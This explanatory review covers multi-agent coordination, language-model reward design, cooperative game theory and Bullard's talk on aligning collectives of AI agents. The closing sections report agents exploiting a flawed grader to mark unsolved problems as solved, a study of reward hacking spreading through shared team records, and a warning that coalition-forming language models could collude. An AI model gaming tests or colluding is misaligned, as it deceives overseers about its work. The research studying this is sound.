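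In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) trained agents to set up a new code each time they met, instead of relying on one fixed in advance. A teacher and a student first saw the same items while the teacher sent a symbol for each. The teacher then used those symbols to describe an item the student couldn't see. Scrambling the symbols during training kept the agents from memorizing a fixed code. This method works with signals that take no effort to send, but the two agents need time together before they have anything important to communicate.

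### Zero-shot coordination since then

Researchers can now learn symmetries in much larger problems. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) looked for relabelings that preserve the total reward of good policies, even if they change other parts of the game. They tested these in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25 in which players can't see their own cards. Agents from separate runs averaged 4.02 together after ordinary training, 8.61 after Other-Play with the game's 120 known symmetries, and 21.64 with 11 learned symmetries. Foerster also co-authored this paper.

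A simpler method also worked well in Hanabi. Many training programs add an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. In 2020, Bullard's team had written that such bonuses could not produce coordination between strangers without further assumptions. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved that a large enough bonus leads every run of an idealized form of training to the same policy. In Hanabi, a large bonus gave the best score so far between separately trained agents, but in some other games the shared policy was very poor. A large bonus would also fail in a referential game where signals carry no penalty, because a policy that treats all signals alike can't communicate anything.

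Sometimes nothing in the problem singles out one option. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues had two agents try to pick the same card from five equivalent ones. Agents trained with Other-Play did no better than chance, even with their training partners. The researchers then let each agent see where its partner's attention was and trained both to focus on the same card before choosing. With this change, agents that had not trained together matched 82% of the time. The method needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training, and the researchers have not yet tested it with people.

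## DeepMind: language-model rewards, coalitions and collective alignment

*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), by Gemp, Anthony and 25 colleagues, including Bullard, surveys the work of DeepMind's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team. The team computed equilibria of games and trained agents to negotiate, form teams and communicate. Some of this work continued subjects Bullard had studied at Facebook, such as coordination with unfamiliar partners. Other projects studied alliances. In simple models of economic competition, agents that learned independently failed to find beneficial alliances, but succeeded once they could make contracts with one another.

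### A language model as the judge

Minae Kwon, Sang Michael Xie and Dorsa Sadigh, all at Stanford, worked with Bullard on *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), which used the language model GPT-3 to judge whether an agent was behaving as the user wanted. In a salary negotiation, for example, one user may want a stubborn agent, while a new employee who cares about getting on with the company may want a versatile one. "Versatile" is hard to write as a formula, and learning it from labeled examples can take many examples.

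The method has five steps:

1. Before training, the user describes the wanted behavior in a phrase or with a few examples.
2. The agent completes an episode, such as one negotiation, and a program turns the outcome into text.
3. The program sends GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's description, the text of the episode, and a question asking whether the episode fits what the user wanted.
4. It converts the answer into a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no.
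5. The reinforcement learning algorithm updates the agent, and the next episode begins.

The researchers mostly used goals for which they could write the correct reward themselves, so they could check GPT-3's judgments. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The agent had to learn a user's preferences, such as rejecting any share below 30%. The researchers gave GPT-3 either ten labeled examples or one example with a short explanation.

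The next task used four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-3 received no examples, only the name of a goal such as equality or total welfare. In the last task, two agents bargained over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps, and one of them had to learn a negotiating style: versatile, push-over, competitive or stubborn. For this task, GPT-3 received three example negotiations with explanations.

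The baseline in the two-player games was GPT-3 without the goal in its prompt. In the other tasks it was a conventional model trained on the same examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first for the judgments and then for the agents trained on them.

| Task | Judgments: baseline | Judgments: GPT-3 | Agent: baseline | Agent: GPT-3 | Agent: correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
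| Ultimatum Game | 67 | 91 | 67 | 90 | 100 |
| Two-player games | 19 | 61 | 54 | 88 | 100 |
| Negotiation | 50 | 90 | 33 | 80 | 84 |

In the two-player games, the agents did better than GPT-3, their judge, because an agent needs to learn only one acceptable outcome, while GPT-3 scored zero if it named any wrong outcome, even along with the right ones. GPT-3's accuracy fell for most goals when the researchers shuffled the payoffs, and they suspected that its training data included the usual versions of these games.

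GPT-3 did much better than the conventional model with one example of the Ultimatum Game, but about the same with ten. Without the explanation that came with the single example, GPT-3's accuracy dropped by about 32 percentage points. The conventional model couldn't read explanations, so GPT-3 had more information. Bullard's doctoral experiments had similarly found that, with little data, people taught a robot more by ticking useful features than by choosing examples.

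In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style, labeled three sample negotiations and explained their labels. They gave the resulting agents an average of 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the reversed labels. An ordinary negotiating agent would have been a harder comparison than one trained to do the opposite.

The styles also had very simple definitions. An agent counted as versatile if it never repeated a proposal, so a series of different but absurd offers would have qualified. A yes-or-no reward also gives no credit for coming close.

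*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a review of the field, called this the first study to use language models to design rewards for reinforcement learning agents. Other researchers have since had language models write the reward function as a program, as Xie, Zhao and colleagues did in *Text2Reward* (2024).

### Sharing the gains

Cooperative game theory is the study of which groups agents form, what each group can achieve and how the members share the gains. It assumes agents can make binding agreements. Bullard and 13 colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a paper on how to share gains so that no group has a reason to leave.

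Suppose that a set of agents, N, earns v(N) by working together, and that any smaller group, or coalition, C could earn v(C) by itself. The agents divide v(N) among themselves, with no negative payments. The division is in the core if

p(C) ≥ v(C) for every coalition C

where p(C) is the total that the members of C receive. If a coalition gets less than v(C), its members can all do better by leaving.

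Sometimes no division is good enough. Suppose that any two of three agents can do a job worth 1, that one agent alone can earn nothing, and that all three together also earn 1. Each pair then has to receive at least 1. Adding the conditions for the three pairs counts every agent twice, which gives

2 × (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) ≥ 3

But the payments add up to 1, and the left side is therefore only 2. So some pair can gain by dropping the third agent, whatever the division.

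The least core is the next best thing. It contains the divisions with the smallest ε (epsilon) for which

p(C) ≥ v(C) − ε for every coalition C

so no coalition can gain more than ε by leaving. In the example, the same addition gives 2 ≥ 3 − 3ε, so ε must be at least 1/3. Equal shares achieve this, since each pair receives 2/3, which is 1/3 less than it could earn alone. No other division does as well.

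With 100 agents there are about 10³⁰ coalitions, far too many to check. An earlier method, by Yan and Procaccia, sampled some of them and solved a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, for that sample. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, avoided the linear program by correcting the payments again and again. Their simplest algorithm works like this:

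1. It starts with equal payments and a chosen ε.
2. It picks a coalition and calculates the shortfall, d = max(0, v(C) − ε − p(C)).
3. It divides d equally among the members of that coalition as extra pay.
4. It moves all the payments to the nearest division that adds up to v(N) and has no negative payments.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the next coalition.

For example, the same three agents, again with ε = 1/3, could start from the unequal payments 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The second and third agents together get 1/3 and should get 2/3. Step 3 gives each of them another 1/6, which brings the total to 4/3. Step 4 then takes 1/9 from everyone, leaving payments of 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9, which are closer to equal.

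For larger games, another version draws random batches of coalitions and averages the corrections. Both versions need ε in advance. Core Lagrangian, the algorithm the researchers tested, also finds ε. It minimizes ε plus a penalty for shortfalls, and raises the penalty's weight while the shortfalls are too large.

They compared Core Lagrangian with the linear program on 2,500 random voting games with 100 players, in which a coalition earns 1 if its members' combined weight reaches a quota. With the same computing time, Core Lagrangian usually found payments with a smaller ε, though the linear program sometimes did better when the quota was near half the expected total weight. They estimated ε from 50,000 sampled coalitions, so they could have missed a coalition with a stronger reason to leave.

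The same mathematics can estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to a model. The data points are the players, and a coalition's value is the quality of a model trained only on its points. The usual method is the Shapley value, which credits each player with the average amount it adds when players join in random order. On housing and diabetes data, removing the points ranked highest by the least core hurt the model more than removing those ranked highest by the Shapley value. The Shapley value did better on people's ratings of 20 chatbots.

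### The 2025 talk

Bullard gave a short talk connecting cooperative game theory with alignment at a workshop in Singapore. According to the organizers' report, *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), more than 150 people attended the event on 23 April 2025. The web page for her talk gives the date as 22 April.

Bullard began with a position paper on levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she described as AI at least as capable as humans at most tasks. She pointed out that such definitions usually describe a single agent, whereas in biology, groups do much of the work. Ants form a bridge with their bodies for other ants to cross, and immune cells attack a cancer cell together. People cooperate deliberately, as when architects and construction workers put up a building that none of them could build alone.

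Groups therefore gain abilities that their members lack, and she expected the same of AI agents. She asked whether a collective that can do more than any of its members is already a step from AGI toward superintelligence. She left that as a philosophical question and then discussed the alignment of collectives as a separate problem.

She proposed using coalitional skill games to structure the problem. *Coalitional Skill Games* (Bachrach and Rosenschein, 2008) had introduced these games, and Yoram Bachrach later coauthored both the team survey and the paper on the core with her. In a skill game, each agent has certain skills and each task requires certain skills. A coalition can do a task if its members together have every required skill. The coalition's value depends on the tasks it can do, and in a simple version it is the sum of those tasks' rewards.

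In Bullard's example, agents working alone could do only one of three tasks, and many of their skills went unused. Putting everyone in one team was better, but she wanted to divide the agents into teams that made the most of their skills. She added that one could subtract a safety cost from the value of the tasks and look for the best trade-off.

### Choosing teams

In an invented example, skill 1 is writing software, skill 2 is testing it and skill 3 is installing it on a company's servers. Agents a and c can write, b can test, and d can test and install. A tested program needs skills 1 and 2 and is worth 4. Installing an update needs skill 3 and is worth 1.

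A team with all three skills could write, approve and install its own software without anyone outside the team seeing it. Suppose the company therefore applies a safety penalty of 5 to any such team.

| Teams | Total without penalty | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and d alone | 1 | 1 |
| One team of four | 5 | 0 |
| ab and cd | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| ab, with c and d alone | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 5 |

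The penalty lowers the best total from 9 to 5, because the company gives up the second program to keep the three skills apart. A penalty like this discourages a dangerous team but doesn't forbid it, so its size matters. If it were 3, the teams ab and cd would earn 9 − 3 = 6, which beats 5, and the best plan would again include a team with all three skills.

Two teams do better than one here only because each team can earn 4 for writing a program. If the company needed just one program, a single team of four would earn 5 without the penalty, and no split could do better, because a team with everyone in it can do every task that any smaller team can.

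In *Coalitional Structure Generation in Skill Games*, Bachrach, Meir and colleagues (2010) studied how to divide agents into teams that earn their rewards independently. In one of their examples, several people need rescuing from a disaster, and each team needs a firefighter, a medic and a stretcher-carrier. The number of possible divisions grows quickly, from 15 for four agents to 115,975 for ten. They proved that finding the best one is NP-hard even with one kind of task, so no known method is fast in every large case.

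The basic model also fits some of Bullard's biological examples poorly. In the model, a second ant with the same skills as the first adds nothing to a team's skills, but ants need many similar ants to form a bridge. Bachrach and colleagues showed that a skill game can represent any pattern of team values, if necessary by giving each agent a unique skill and adding tasks for particular combinations of agents. But the planner then has to know in advance what each combination can achieve, and nobody knows that yet for new abilities that emerge from a group.

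### Skills, costs and stability in practice

Even in ordinary cases, a planner has to know the agents' skills, the value of each task and the safety costs. Skills are rarely all-or-nothing, and in *An Efficient Vector-Based Representation for Coalitional Games*, Tran-Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues gave agents levels of skill. Several researchers have since studied teams of agents built on language models. Bullard did not co-write any of the 2026 studies described here.

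*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) subtracts penalties for delay, duplicated work and the risk of errors or unsafe actions from a team's value. A simple program added one agent at a time while the expected gain exceeded the penalty for using that agent. In simulations with eight candidates, it used about two agents on average and achieved 99.5% of the best possible value, while using all eight achieved 38.8%. The program's result fell as low as 66% when the value estimates were noisy or when, contrary to the theory's assumption, agents' contributions did not diminish as the team grew. The agents were simulated and their values were invented. For real agents, the risk of an unsafe action is probably among the hardest numbers to estimate.

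Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let language models choose their own teams. Six agents, based on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, repeatedly decided whether to stay in their team or move. The researchers called a division stable if no single agent wanted to move. This differs from the core, which also considers groups leaving together. The share of episodes ending in a stable division was 41.8% with ordinary prompts and 73.2% with prompts that guided the agents through skills, expected performance and coordination costs.

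Groups that mixed models answered questions more accurately than groups built on one model (81% compared with 68% to 76%), but they were stable less often than groups of only GPT-4 or only Claude agents. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

A team can be stable and perform well without being aligned. If three agents fix prices and divide the profits so that none has an incentive to leave, their cartel is stable and productive. Guo and colleagues warned that the ability to form coalitions could help language models collude.

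### When cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from their teammates. In a simulation by other DeepMind researchers, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted, 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After they had solved 37 correctly, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

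In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this kind of spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests, but agents could report the faulty test instead. In most experiments, the agents used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

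Only 7% of these agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, with 20% still cheating, but 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted.

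The instructions, rather than the teammates, caused some of this cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in other kinds of work.

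Still, the results support Bullard's view that aligning a collective is a separate problem. They also show a gap in the skill-game approach, where a team's safety cost depends on who is in it. In Vaid's experiments, agents with the same skills and the same rule behaved very differently depending on what they had seen. Eslami's framework includes a cost for each communication channel, partly because errors can spread through it, but leaves choosing teams and channels together to future work.

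The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Better training of individual agents may therefore solve part of the problem. But testing each agent alone would not have shown which ones were safe in a team, since gpt-5.6-luna also rarely cheated alone.
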